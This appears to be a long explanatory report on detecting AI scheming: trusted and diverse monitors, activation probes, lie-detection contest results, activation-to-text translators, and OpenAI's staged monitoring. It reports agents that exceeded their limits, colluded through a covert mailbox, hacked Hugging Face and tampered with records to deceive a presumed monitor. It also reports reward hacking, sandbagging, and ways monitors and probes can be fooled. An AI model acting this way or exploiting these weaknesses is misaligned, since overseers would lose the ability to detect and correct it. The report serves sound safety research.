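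Cotra said in 2023 that she did not know which tests and arguments would convince her that a model had no deep motive to escape human control. She called this question, in some sense, the heart of the alignment problem. METR's investigators faced a practical version of it, because they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They also worried that reading about so many agents cooperating might have made collusion more salient to it.

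### A monitor too weak to scheme

One option is to monitor with an older or smaller model that the developer believes is incapable of scheming successfully. It might be unable to plan over long periods, recognise a test or keep a deception consistent. Researchers call this model a trusted monitor and call the more capable model it watches untrusted. The developer trusts the monitor because its abilities are limited, and does not need to be confident that its intentions are good.

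The advantage is that developers can measure ability more easily than motive, as Cotra noted. A model might still sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to keep its developer from restricting it, as David Duvenaud explained on the podcast AXRP (2025). But a model has to be fairly capable to sandbag, so the risk should be smaller for a model that also does poorly on tasks where it has no reason to hide its ability.

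A weak monitor may miss what a stronger model does. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether any monitor could be clever enough to understand the monitored model's tricks but too limited to betray its developer. For some work, the answer is probably yes. A small model can notice that an agent deleted a log or wrote down a plan to cheat, even if it could not have done the agent's task. It is much less likely to notice a subtle flaw in a new encryption method.

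In the worst case, a mediocre trusted monitor may be more useful than several strong untrusted ones. Suppose a trusted monitor that catches 40% of misbehaviour joins the panel of five, and a flag from any monitor counts. This raises the catch rate from zero to 40% if all five are schemers, though it changes almost nothing if they are honest. A schemer that misbehaved five times would have a 92% chance of being flagged at least once, provided the trusted monitor's misses were independent. They might not be, because a schemer that understood the monitor would choose offences it always misses. The developer can make this harder by keeping the monitor's instructions secret and giving it more time, or by having several copies of it examine different parts of the work.

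### Monitors with different origins and goals

A developer can also use monitors from other companies, or train monitors on different data and for different purposes. This weakens all three premises, because the monitors are then less likely to share a hidden goal, have less reason to help one another and are less able to predict one another.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) draws on how people police markets to propose overseer agents with no stake in the other agents' reward. The overseers would watch results, such as prices or task outputs, for suspiciously stable patterns of coordination, and would search messages, shared memory and instructions to software tools for hidden signals. They could then slow the agents down or refer the case to a person. Rewarding the overseers separately removes an ordinary incentive to collude, as it does for human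 regulators, but it cannot remove a hidden goal that the overseers acquired in their own training.

The fact that two models come from different companies is also weak evidence that their motives differ. The models that protected their peers came from several developers in the United States and China. A monitor from another company may share more motives with the monitored model than its developer realises, just as it may share more mistakes. Human regulators face prison if they take bribes, and they have families and reputations outside the market they police. It is not clear what would give a model similar reasons not to collude.

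Still, partial variety is useful. If one of the five monitors had an origin so different that the shared cause did not affect it, and it had an independent 20% chance of being a schemer, the chance that all five were schemers would fall from 20% to 4%. A developer would gain more from one very different monitor than from four that differ slightly.

### A monitor without goals

Bengio's Scientist AI proposal targets the first premise. Companies currently train models to imitate what people write and then to produce answers that people rate highly. Bengio believes that both stages give models goals that nobody chose. He would instead train a model to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. The result would be a predictor with no preference about what happens.

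As a monitor, such a predictor would examine each action that an untrusted agent proposes. For example, it might estimate the probability that a command will destroy the company's backups, and the system would block the command if the estimate was too high. A predictor with no goals would gain nothing by protecting the agent, so the developer would not have to offer it a better deal than the agent does or prevent the two from communicating.

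Bengio argues that, under certain training conditions, he can prove there is a vanishingly small chance that the predictor will cause harm through goals of its own. The proof would not cover harm caused by people misusing the predictor. He has also extended the design to agents, by asking the predictor which actions would achieve a user's goal safely. The simpler version is enough for monitoring, which Bengio regards as the near-term use.

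In the April interview, Bengio said he had not yet published the mathematics. LawZero, the organisation he founded to develop the idea, had raised about $35 million, but training such a model from scratch at the scale of the leading models would cost billions. Developers could reduce that cost by reusing most existing techniques and data. Critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, and worry that it will arrive too late to matter. Bengio replied that the stakes justify trying several approaches at once, and that companies should not use untrusted models to design their successors in the meantime.

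Even a predictor with no goals could be wrong. If it estimates a 3% risk for an action that is really sabotage, the developer has to decide whether to block every action with a 3% risk, which means trading missed sabotage against false alarms. A scheming agent could also look for harmful actions whose risk the predictor underestimates. And a developer could not confirm that the predictor has no goals by testing its answers, since a clever schemer would give the same answers in a test. Trust in the predictor would have to rest on the proof and on evidence that the training met the proof's conditions.

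## Detectors that read a model's internal activity

A probe takes the monitored model's activations as input instead of text, and combines them into a score. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a conversation. A probe can be so simple that nobody needs a proof that it has no goals. People would need such a proof for Bengio's predictor, which would have to be a very capable model.

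### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, usually several thousand of them, and passes the list on to the next layer. To build a linear probe, a developer chooses a layer, runs the model on examples that people have labelled honest or deceptive, and saves the list of numbers for each. The developer then fits a set of weights, w, one for each number in the list, and an offset, b, so that deceptive examples score high and honest ones low. For new activations, h, the score is:

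score = w·h + b

The probe computes a score, w·h, by multiplying each number in h by its weight in w and adding up the results. It raises a flag if the score is above a threshold.

Suppose a model had only two activations and the developer had four labelled examples:

| Example | Activations | Score with weights 2 and −1 and offset −1.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Honest | (0, 3) | −4.5 |
| Honest | (2, 3) | −0.5 |
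| Deceptive | (2, 2) | 0.5 |
| Deceptive | (4, 2) | 4.5 |

One way to find the weights is to subtract the average of the honest examples, (1, 3), from the average of the deceptive ones, (3, 2), which gives weights of 2 and −1. The offset of −1.5 puts a score of 0 halfway between the two averages. With a threshold of 0, the probe classifies all four examples correctly. If a new text produces activations of (3, 4), its score is 2 × 3 − 4 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the probe flags it. A threshold of 1 would clear the new text, but the probe would then miss the deceptive example that also scored 0.5.

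A real transcript contains thousands of tokens, each with its own score, so the developer also has to decide how to combine the scores. If one innocent token in 1,000 scores above the threshold, and one such score is enough to flag a transcript, the probe will flag about 63% of innocent transcripts that are 1,000 tokens long. Averaging the scores avoids this, but a brief lie in a long transcript may then raise the average too little to trigger a flag.

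In her 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra suggested training a small model to watch a larger one's internal activity and note when it resembled the activity during past deceptions. A linear probe is about the smallest model that could do this. If the monitored model has 5,000 activations per token, the probe needs 5,000 multiplications per token, whereas a judge with nine billion weights needs roughly nine billion. The monitored model has already computed the activations. Using a probe requires access to them, which an AI company's outside customers normally lack. Each model also needs its own probe, because the same position in the list of activations can mean something different in another model.

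### A detector without a motive

The deception team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argues for probes in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). Probes are white-box tools, which read a model's internals, while black-box monitors have access only to its words and actions. A linear probe has no goals, so a scheming model cannot bargain with it. It also does the same calculation in tests as in real use, so it can't hold back its performance until the developer trusts it.

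To show how black-box monitors can fail, FAR.AI's deception team trained several models with specific faults. One was a safety monitor that judged nearly all transcripts accurately but always approved its own transcripts when they gave help with biological weapons, even though they weren't labelled as its own. Another wrote programs that worked only on the test case it had seen, and argued that a general solution was unnecessary. A small monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted the argument even after the researchers had warned it about this trick. A third used the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and denied the habit unless the questioner gave a password.

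These models show that such failures are possible, but the team built the faults in deliberately, so the demonstrations don't indicate how often they would arise by themselves or whether a probe would have caught them. The argument for probes is more theoretical. A model could learn to answer "no" by reflex when asked if it is misaligned, but a model that lies only when it expects to get away with it has to keep track of the truth and of the fact that it is hiding something. The team argues that this record must exist somewhere in the activations, where a detector could find it.

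A scheming model can't collude with a probe, but it might learn to think in a way that the probe does not detect. The team believes that ordinary reinforcement learning is less likely to teach a model to do this than to teach it to fool a monitor that reads text. Training mostly rewards outputs, so it puts less pressure on internal representations, and a model that suppressed them would tend to lose some of its abilities. This would no longer hold if the developer penalised the model whenever the probe flagged it, because training would then act directly on the activations. Baker and colleagues' model learned to obscure its written reasoning under a similar penalty.

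A probe's simplicity also doesn't make it easy to interpret. Anyone can read its weights, but they don't show what the weighted sum represents. In the example with two activations, the first number might rise when the model deceives someone, or when it gives a short answer. If all the deceptive examples were short, the probe would do equally well on them in either case. A probe that detected short answers instead of deception would be making the same sort of mistake as Cotra's network, which learned to recognise red instead of the shape of a thneeb.

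Careful choice of examples can rule out some of these shortcuts. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a probe from cases in which a model was instructed to lie, comparing those where it lied with those where it stayed honest. Every case included the instruction, so the probe could not succeed by detecting it.

### Probes for reward hacking

Researchers can also check what a probe has learned by running the model on a large amount of ordinary text and seeing which passages score highest. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining neural networks, did this in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). It had found its signal by subtracting averages, as in the example above, using simple artificial pieces of code. One of the highest-scoring passages was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on a speed test without being fast in normal use. Another described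 a model that converted aerial photographs into street maps and back, and cheated by hiding the information it would need in a nearly invisible pattern.

Neither passage looks much like the code that produced the signal, so the probe had evidently learned something broader than a quirk of those examples. But the model was only reading these passages about cheating, so a probe based on this signal might also flag an agent that discusses another agent's cheating, or one that considers a shortcut and rejects it.

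Goodfire studied three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. This figure measures something different from Zhang's, which is that about 2% of real coding sessions contained severe misrepresentation of success. Goodfire's examples of reward hacking include behaviour that many people would regard as minor, such as reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution when told to work it out.

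The company reports that its probes detect reward hacking effectively, generalise well beyond their training data, and catch cases that models reading the reasoning trace miss. The last result matters most for a developer who already monitors reasoning traces. However, high rates of hacking make a detector look more practical, because far more of its flags are correct at a base rate of 50% than at 2%.

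Goodfire considers it too slow and expensive to have a second language model read everything, and points to an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. If each had only 2,000 tokens, reading them all once at $1 per million tokens would cost nearly $1 million. A large company could afford that for a single investigation, but agents' transcripts can be hundreds of times longer, and a training run constantly produces new ones.

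A probe is fast enough to pause a training run while the model is still hacking. Its flags can also help developers find broken or impossible tasks and repair them before training continues. Repairing tasks seems a better use of the flags than penalising the model, because Hochberg's analysis suggests that a penalty is most likely to teach the model to hide its hacking when the task is impossible.

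### Signals that reverse

The evidence on detecting lies is much less encouraging. In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest, a contest to build the best detector of lies told by versions of three models with between 27 and 120 billion weights. Some versions had extra training to lie in a particular style, and one of these claimed that Somalia was a type of pasta. EleutherAI's team led for most of the month, but SAIN Groningen overtook it on the last day.

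In one track, teams could use only text, including answers to further questions, and a small judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the other, they could also read the suspected model's activations. The figures below are AUROC scores for two sets of transcripts, Iris and Notus. AUROC measures how often a detector scores a lie higher than an honest answer, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Iris, Nemotron | Iris, Qwen | Iris, Gemma | Notus, average |
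|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Organisers' judge, text only | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' probe A | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Organisers' probe B | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Organisers' probe C | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, with internals | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Probe B was almost perfect on Qwen's answers and no better than guessing on Nemotron's. Probe C did worse than guessing on Gemma's answers, scoring an honest answer higher than a lie about two times in three. Chance is unlikely to explain this. Each set had 400 transcripts, and if half of them contained lies, a probe that guessed at random would score lies above honest answers less than 44% of the time in only about one test in 40.

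During the contest, EleutherAI's team trained more than ten probes, which often did well on the practice data but no better than chance on the leaderboard. The team later tested its five remaining probes on 28 datasets covering factual lies, secret-keeping, sandbagging, concealment by agents and other kinds of deception. Every probe did very well on some datasets, but on at least one it gave a statistically significant inverted signal, scoring deceptive examples lower than honest ones.

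The earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first activation actually tracked short answers, and the developer's deceptive examples were short. In a new dataset, the honest answers might be single words with activations of (3, 2), and the lies might be long stories with activations of (1, 3). The probe would score the honest answers 2.5 and the lies −2.5.

A developer who knew that a probe was inverted could correct it by reversing the sign of its score. But the developer can discover the inversion only with labelled examples from the new setting, and monitors are most needed in settings where nobody has any. Until the inversion is discovered, the probe does more harm than a random one because it consistently rates misbehaviour as less suspicious than normal behaviour.

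EleutherAI's researchers think the probes pick up real signals whose meaning changes with the context. They suggest running several narrow probes, which might detect whether a reply is terse or inaccurate, or whether the model changed course halfway. These results could then determine how other detectors examine the reply. Their own entry counted a linear probe's result only when the transcript included tool use and the judge found no factual claims to check.

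In their text-only method, the judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspected model's reply. It then rewrote that reply as a numbered list of factual claims, leaving out the tone and the hedging. Finally, it chose between "honest" and "deceptive", once with each option first, so that a preference for the first option would cancel out. This method's average score across all six combinations of model and dataset was 0.926, and adding information from the model's internals raised it only to 0.945. Most of that information came from showing the suspected model its own conversation as though it were auditing someone else, and measuring how strongly it leaned towards "no" when asked whether the reply was honest. This self-assessment worked very well for Qwen but not for the other two model families.

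The judge's success may not carry over to more serious deception. Most of the lies concerned facts about the world, which a judge can check from its own knowledge. EleutherAI tested the role of this knowledge with 120 trivia questions, half of which Gemma could reliably answer and half of which it reliably failed. Every question was paired with the same reply, in which the model apologised and said it didn't know. The identical replies contained no evidence of lying, but three judges still distinguished false denials from true ones with AUROC scores between 0.66 and 0.76. Classifying the denials only by whether the judge model could answer the question scored about 0.82.

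The judges probably assumed that Gemma knew what they knew, and in most cases they were right. That assumption doesn't help when a model lies about its own plans. The researchers also note that an agent on a long task can mislead people by leaving things out, without making a false claim that a judge could check. A signal from inside the model would be far more valuable in these cases, if a developer could find one that stayed reliable.

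### When is an example really deceptive?

Probes need labelled examples for both training and testing. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have them. The contest counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief, which the organisers established by asking the model several times without any pressure to lie. The definition comes from an earlier dataset, Liars' Bench. One of the lies in that dataset would be unlikely to mislead anyone. The model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg.

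Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind want detectors for strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome. A scheming model would do this, but so far researchers have only been able to study behaviour that resembles it.

Some of that behaviour may be reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, and have no idea what its owner believes. If it keeps whining even when its owner is plainly sceptical, reflex is the likelier explanation. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to give wrong answers to users called Alice. The model was probably responding to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

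A model that summarised loan applications is harder to classify. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its bias, or may just have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they would want further experiments, such as changing what the model believes about its reader and seeing if the wording changes.

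Role-play causes a different problem. Chatbots have usually avoided deception in their normal role as assistants, so researchers often place them in a fictional scenario that encourages it. The model may then be playing a dishonest character because the prompt seems to call for one. A probe trained on these examples could learn to recognise fiction instead of deception. The developer might not notice, because the probe would score very well on a test set built from similar scenarios.

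A prompt can also change what a model believes. If a prompt describes a company merger that never took place, and the model later tells a user about the merger, the statement looks like a lie because it contradicts what the model would have said without the prompt. But the model may have believed the prompt.

Researchers have tried to work around these difficulties. They can ignore intentions and look for any statement the model believes to be false, as the contest did, but they still have to establish what the model believes. They can label transcripts by what the model wrote in its reasoning trace, which Smith and colleagues consider sound for the models of 2025. But a monitor reading the reasoning could already catch those cases, and a probe would be most useful where the model wrote nothing incriminating. Researchers can also train a model to deceive, but they have to work out what motivates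 the trained model. Finally, they can train a probe on simple deceptions and hope it recognises complex ones. This might work, but confirming it would require the examples of complex deception that researchers lack. Smith and colleagues find these approaches valuable but doubt that they are enough.

Reward hacking is easier to label because people don't need to know what an agent believed to check whether it altered a test or copied an answer. This may partly explain why Goodfire's probes seem to generalise better than the contest's.

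### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what its developer chose to look for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more open-ended tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. It uses three copies of the same model. The first stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the translator, receives the activations for one token and writes a short description of them. The third receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original activations.

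Nobody knows in advance what a correct description would be, so training rewards the translator for descriptions from which the third copy can rebuild the activations accurately. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure the accuracy as:

share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean)

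The score ranges from 0 for always guessing the mean to 1 for perfect rebuilding. The translator writes nonsense at first, because the model has never taken activations as input. The researchers therefore start by training the second and third copies on text summaries, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The main training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic used the tool to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the translations showed this suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never expressed it. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. The researchers can't check these figures against the model's true beliefs, but the measured suspicion fell when they rewrote tests to look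 more realistic, as it should have if the tool was working. This helps with schemers that recognise tests, because a developer can give less weight to good behaviour in a test that the model seems to have recognised.

The company also tried the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An AI auditor using the translations identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools for studying the model's internals. At a success rate of 13%, 20 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of including the right answer, but the developer would still have to recognise which answer was right.

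The translations are sometimes wrong. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme about a rabbit, one translation included a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are invented, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the translations of neighbouring tokens. To test whether the translations captured information that the model used, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes throughout a translation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme accordingly.

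The computation required also limits the tool. It generates hundreds of tokens to describe the activations for a single token, so translating a whole 100,000-token transcript, at 300 tokens per description, would take 30 million tokens. Anthropic calls this impractical for monitoring a model throughout its training. The Jacobian lens is much simpler. At each layer, it uses one fixed linear calculation to turn the activations into a list of concepts that the model may be using. It doesn't need a language model to produce the list, but someone still has to work out what the concepts mean together. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates*, though their results are preliminary.

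Anthropic is relying more on tools that read a model's internal activity. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that models can do more without writing their reasoning down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic now bases some production monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

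### Can the translator be trusted?

Unlike a linear probe, a translator requires some trust in a language model. The translator starts as a copy of the model it examines, so if that model is a schemer, the translator may inherit its hidden goal.

The translator's training still gives it some reason to be accurate. If it leaves out something that strongly affects the activations, the third copy will rebuild them less well and the translator will earn a lower reward. It also sees the activations for only one token at a time and has no information about what will happen to the model if the translator reveals a plot.

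However, a score of 0.6 to 0.8 means that 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations remains unexplained. A secret plan might account for so little of the variation that leaving it out would barely lower the score. The two trained copies might also come to use a harmless phrase for a dangerous idea, since the reward depends only on rebuilding the numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this reward requires the descriptions to be readable or true to what the activations contain. To keep the descriptions readable, they rely on the initial training with summaries and on a penalty on the translator for drifting too far. These risks are speculative, unlike the invented details, which have been observed.

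A developer can test the translator by giving the monitored model a secret and seeing whether the translations mention it. They can also compare the translations with a probe's results, and investigate when the probe gives a high deception score but the translation looks innocent. But a translator that passed these tests might still omit something no one had thought to test for.

The developer needs much less trust in the translator when it does report something, because the developer can then look for evidence that doesn't depend on the translator. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the translations suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers followed this up and found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the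 original language.

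## How monitors are combined and used in practice

A developer can combine monitors in stages, with probes scanning all the work and slower, more capable models examining what the probes flag. OpenAI monitors its internal agents this way.

### OpenAI's staged system

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor based on GPT-5.4 that reviewed its internal coding agents and flagged problems within 30 minutes. According to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, in standard deployments the monitor had access to the whole conversation, including the reasoning trace, the agent's commands and their results. People reviewed only the interactions that looked problematic.

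By 29 October, OpenAI had four automated monitoring layers, numbered 0 to 3. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, layer 1 is a model that reviews the work, layer 2 is an agent that investigates, and layer 3 is a further automated investigation. Human responders come last and are meant to intervene before an incident gets worse.

In a staged system, each stage passes its suspicious cases to the next, which can find out more about them. A probe gives only a score, but a reviewing model can point to what looks wrong in a transcript. An investigating agent with the right tools could open a file that the monitored agent claims to have repaired, or search for other agents that did the same thing.

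The developer has to decide how much of one stage's opinion to pass on to the next. A reviewer's explanation saves the investigator time but may bias it, since Shahriar and colleagues found that an earlier verdict could sway a model's judgement of the same code. Even without an explanation, an investigator that receives only flagged work can infer that another monitor rated it suspicious. Mixing in a random sample of unflagged work makes that inference less reliable.

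The sample's main purpose is to estimate misses. Later stages never see what the first stage clears, so the number of confirmed cases doesn't show how many the first stage missed. Suppose that the probes flag 100,000 of a million transcripts, and that the later stages confirm misbehaviour in 800 of them. The developer then investigates some of the 900,000 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random. If the investigation itself makes no mistakes, the results might be:

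| Unflagged transcripts checked | Misbehaving ones found | Likely number among all 900,000 | Miss rate of the probes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3,000 | 3 | about 900 | about 53% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 to 900 | 0 to 53% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0 to 90 | 0 to 10% |

The ranges use a rule from statistics: if a random sample of n cases contains no misbehaviour, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate in the rest is below 3 ÷ n. Even if a developer checked 3,000 unflagged transcripts and found no misbehaviour, the probes could still be missing half of all misbehaviour. The estimate of 900 in the first row is also rough, because it depends on only three cases. Checking more of the transcripts that scored just below the threshold would find ordinary near misses more efficiently than random sampling, but it would not find cases where a probe's signal had reversed, because those would have some of the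 lowest scores.

In March, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitoring misses on open-ended real work, IT Brief UK reported. It said this would require more targeted tests and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. Its October description lists audits of current internal traffic, red-teaming, and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

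These methods have different weaknesses. Recorded incidents are realistic, but a test built from them leaves out any misbehaviour that has always escaped notice. Simulated attacks can include new kinds of misbehaviour, but only those that someone thought of. An audit of real traffic avoids both problems but requires reading a great deal of innocent work. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported that outside testers also found weaknesses in the system as it stood in July.

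### What the monitors found

OpenAI's March figures covered tens of millions of runs by coding agents. The most common problems were agents getting round restrictions, being deceptive and concealing uncertainty, each affecting less than 1% of the traffic. OpenAI had seen no scheming, sabotage or sandbagging in real use, although these appeared in artificial tests.

A rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 100,000 cases in every ten million runs, so the severity of the cases matters as much as their number. The monitor also found every incident that employees reported, and some that they didn't report. This is useful evidence because the employees' reports were a separate source. But employees are most likely to notice crude misbehaviour, which is probably also the easiest kind for a monitor to catch. The monitor found no scheming, but this is weaker evidence because a monitor that couldn't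 recognise scheming would also have found none.

In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would investigate and disclose misalignment, and came with six reports from the previous six months. In one, an unreleased research model's notes to itself included "jailbreak-like instructions" to disregard its normal constraints. In another, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, in order to obtain a citation. OpenAI discovered all six cases during training or evaluation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). An industry analyst quoted there welcomed the framework but noted that the process was still internal and voluntary. The reports show outsiders what kinds of misbehaviour occur, but six selected cases do not show how common each kind is.

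OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence: fixed tests that measure known risks, audits that deliberately put a model's alignment under stress, and monitoring during training and use. Only monitoring can catch a model misbehaving in work that nobody designed as a test.

### Using people's reactions as a clue

OpenAI also uses models to search conversations with ChatGPT, where users' settings allow it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that relies partly on users' reactions. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then consider whether ChatGPT caused this. The judges quote their evidence, and models then group the cases to find common themes.

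In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows without making a backup. A monitor would have had difficulty recognising the mistake from the code alone, but it became obvious when the user reported that all their data had gone. In another case, ChatGPT said it would work in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours before it said it couldn't do the work.

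Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave. Mood is therefore a helpful but limited filter. If the mood worsened in one conversation in ten, judges who read only those conversations would see about 18% of the violations. Sycophancy would be especially easy to miss, because someone who enjoys flattery has no reason to become upset.

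Sheahan had the judges rate the severity of problems, from 0 to 7, in conversations that human experts had labelled. GPT-5's ratings were more accurate than o3's, and o3's were more accurate than o1's. The stronger judges also struck a better balance between finding real problems and avoiding false alarms. Sheahan expects such detection to keep improving as models do. That seems reasonable for mistakes like the deleted rows, but the monitored models will improve too, and their remaining mistakes may be harder to see. Monitors a year newer did hardly any better on METR's sandbagging test, which is a reason for caution.

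### The evaluation without a monitor

A monitor can flag misbehaviour only in the work it receives. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the evaluation they were taking.

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and has to exploit that vulnerability to retrieve a secret code. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had tasks they could not honestly complete. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from one internal repository. An agent could create folders there and leave messages for others in the folder names.

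OpenAI had already had trouble with this repository. On 26 June, agents found a way to gain administrator access to it. On 4 July, their heavy use of it caused an outage, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some evaluations while it dealt with the vulnerability, and on 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the agents' messages. It allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. Agents in the new runs were exchanging messages again within a day, and late on 8 July one of them started what became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

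OpenAI later stated that the reasoning monitor it had deployed by the time of its report would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). Henry therefore sees the incident as an argument for monitoring, and says so in reply to a physicist who had cited it as proof that monitoring doesn't work.

The agents' reasoning makes OpenAI's statement plausible. One agent called the repository "a covert mailbox among agents", and METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their tasks. Still, it is easier to say that a monitor would have caught an attack once you know what the attack looked like. Monitoring a hacking benchmark is also unusually difficult because honest agents are trying to break into systems too. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so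 even a low false-alarm rate could have left the security team with many innocent runs to review.

For an alert to help, people would also have had to stop the right activity. They responded to the outage on 4 July and dealt with the administrator access, but the agents could still communicate through the new repository. With a monitor, people might have seen that the messages were the larger problem.

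The incident is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier figures for coverage. In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside its monitoring, mainly in custom or local set-ups. METR later estimated that monitors covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic in the system as it existed up to 21 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The figures may differ because the March system monitored coding agents, whereas METR's estimate concerns agent traffic in general. A company could monitor nearly all the coding its staff delegate to agents and still leave a whole class of experiments unmonitored.

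In August, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). These measures do not depend on detecting misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes combining monitoring with alignment training, sandboxes and safeguards that block actions.

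### AI models as investigators

METR's investigation of the incident gave AI readers a harder task than deciding whether to flag one transcript. METR wanted to know what roughly 1,300 agents had done, in what order and why. It used GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed large trees of sub-agents, to search for patterns and pick out a small number of passages for people to inspect.

The $400,000 of computing paid for extensive rereading of the transcripts. OpenAI raised the investigating agents' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million, and then to 400 million. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens each, the agents could have read them all once in about 16 minutes at the final limit. OpenAI also had to give the agents a version of Sol without its usual filters against cyberattacks, which had initially interfered with the investigation. Developers who might need a monitor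 in an emergency would benefit from checking beforehand whether its filters will stop it from reading the evidence.

METR described its AI analysts as "often-unreliable". One of them left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts wrote well over 1,000 pages, which were often hard to understand, and they often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators tried to check this work but had to defer to it substantially.

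GPT-5's 98% catch rate on reward hacking came from a test in which the monitor only had to score transcripts for a known type of misbehaviour. METR's analysts, by contrast, had to decide what was important, connect events across many transcripts and explain them fairly. A high score on labelled transcripts is therefore weak evidence that a model can carry out the later, investigative stages of a system like OpenAI's.

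METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Better prompts reduced some of them. But without AI, the investigators could not have done the work in the time they had, and they would have known far less about what had happened.

The investigators could be more confident in the analysis where they could check it. To find out how complete their records were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. When they had to reconstruct the times of the agents' actions, they tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved.

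Some of the records were misleading because agents had tampered with them. The agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes without using the vulnerability. After reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they believed that a model would check their transcripts to see whether they had obtained the codes in the intended way. They put a lot of effort into deceiving this monitor, but OpenAI ran no such check, and they could have earned full marks by submitting the codes.

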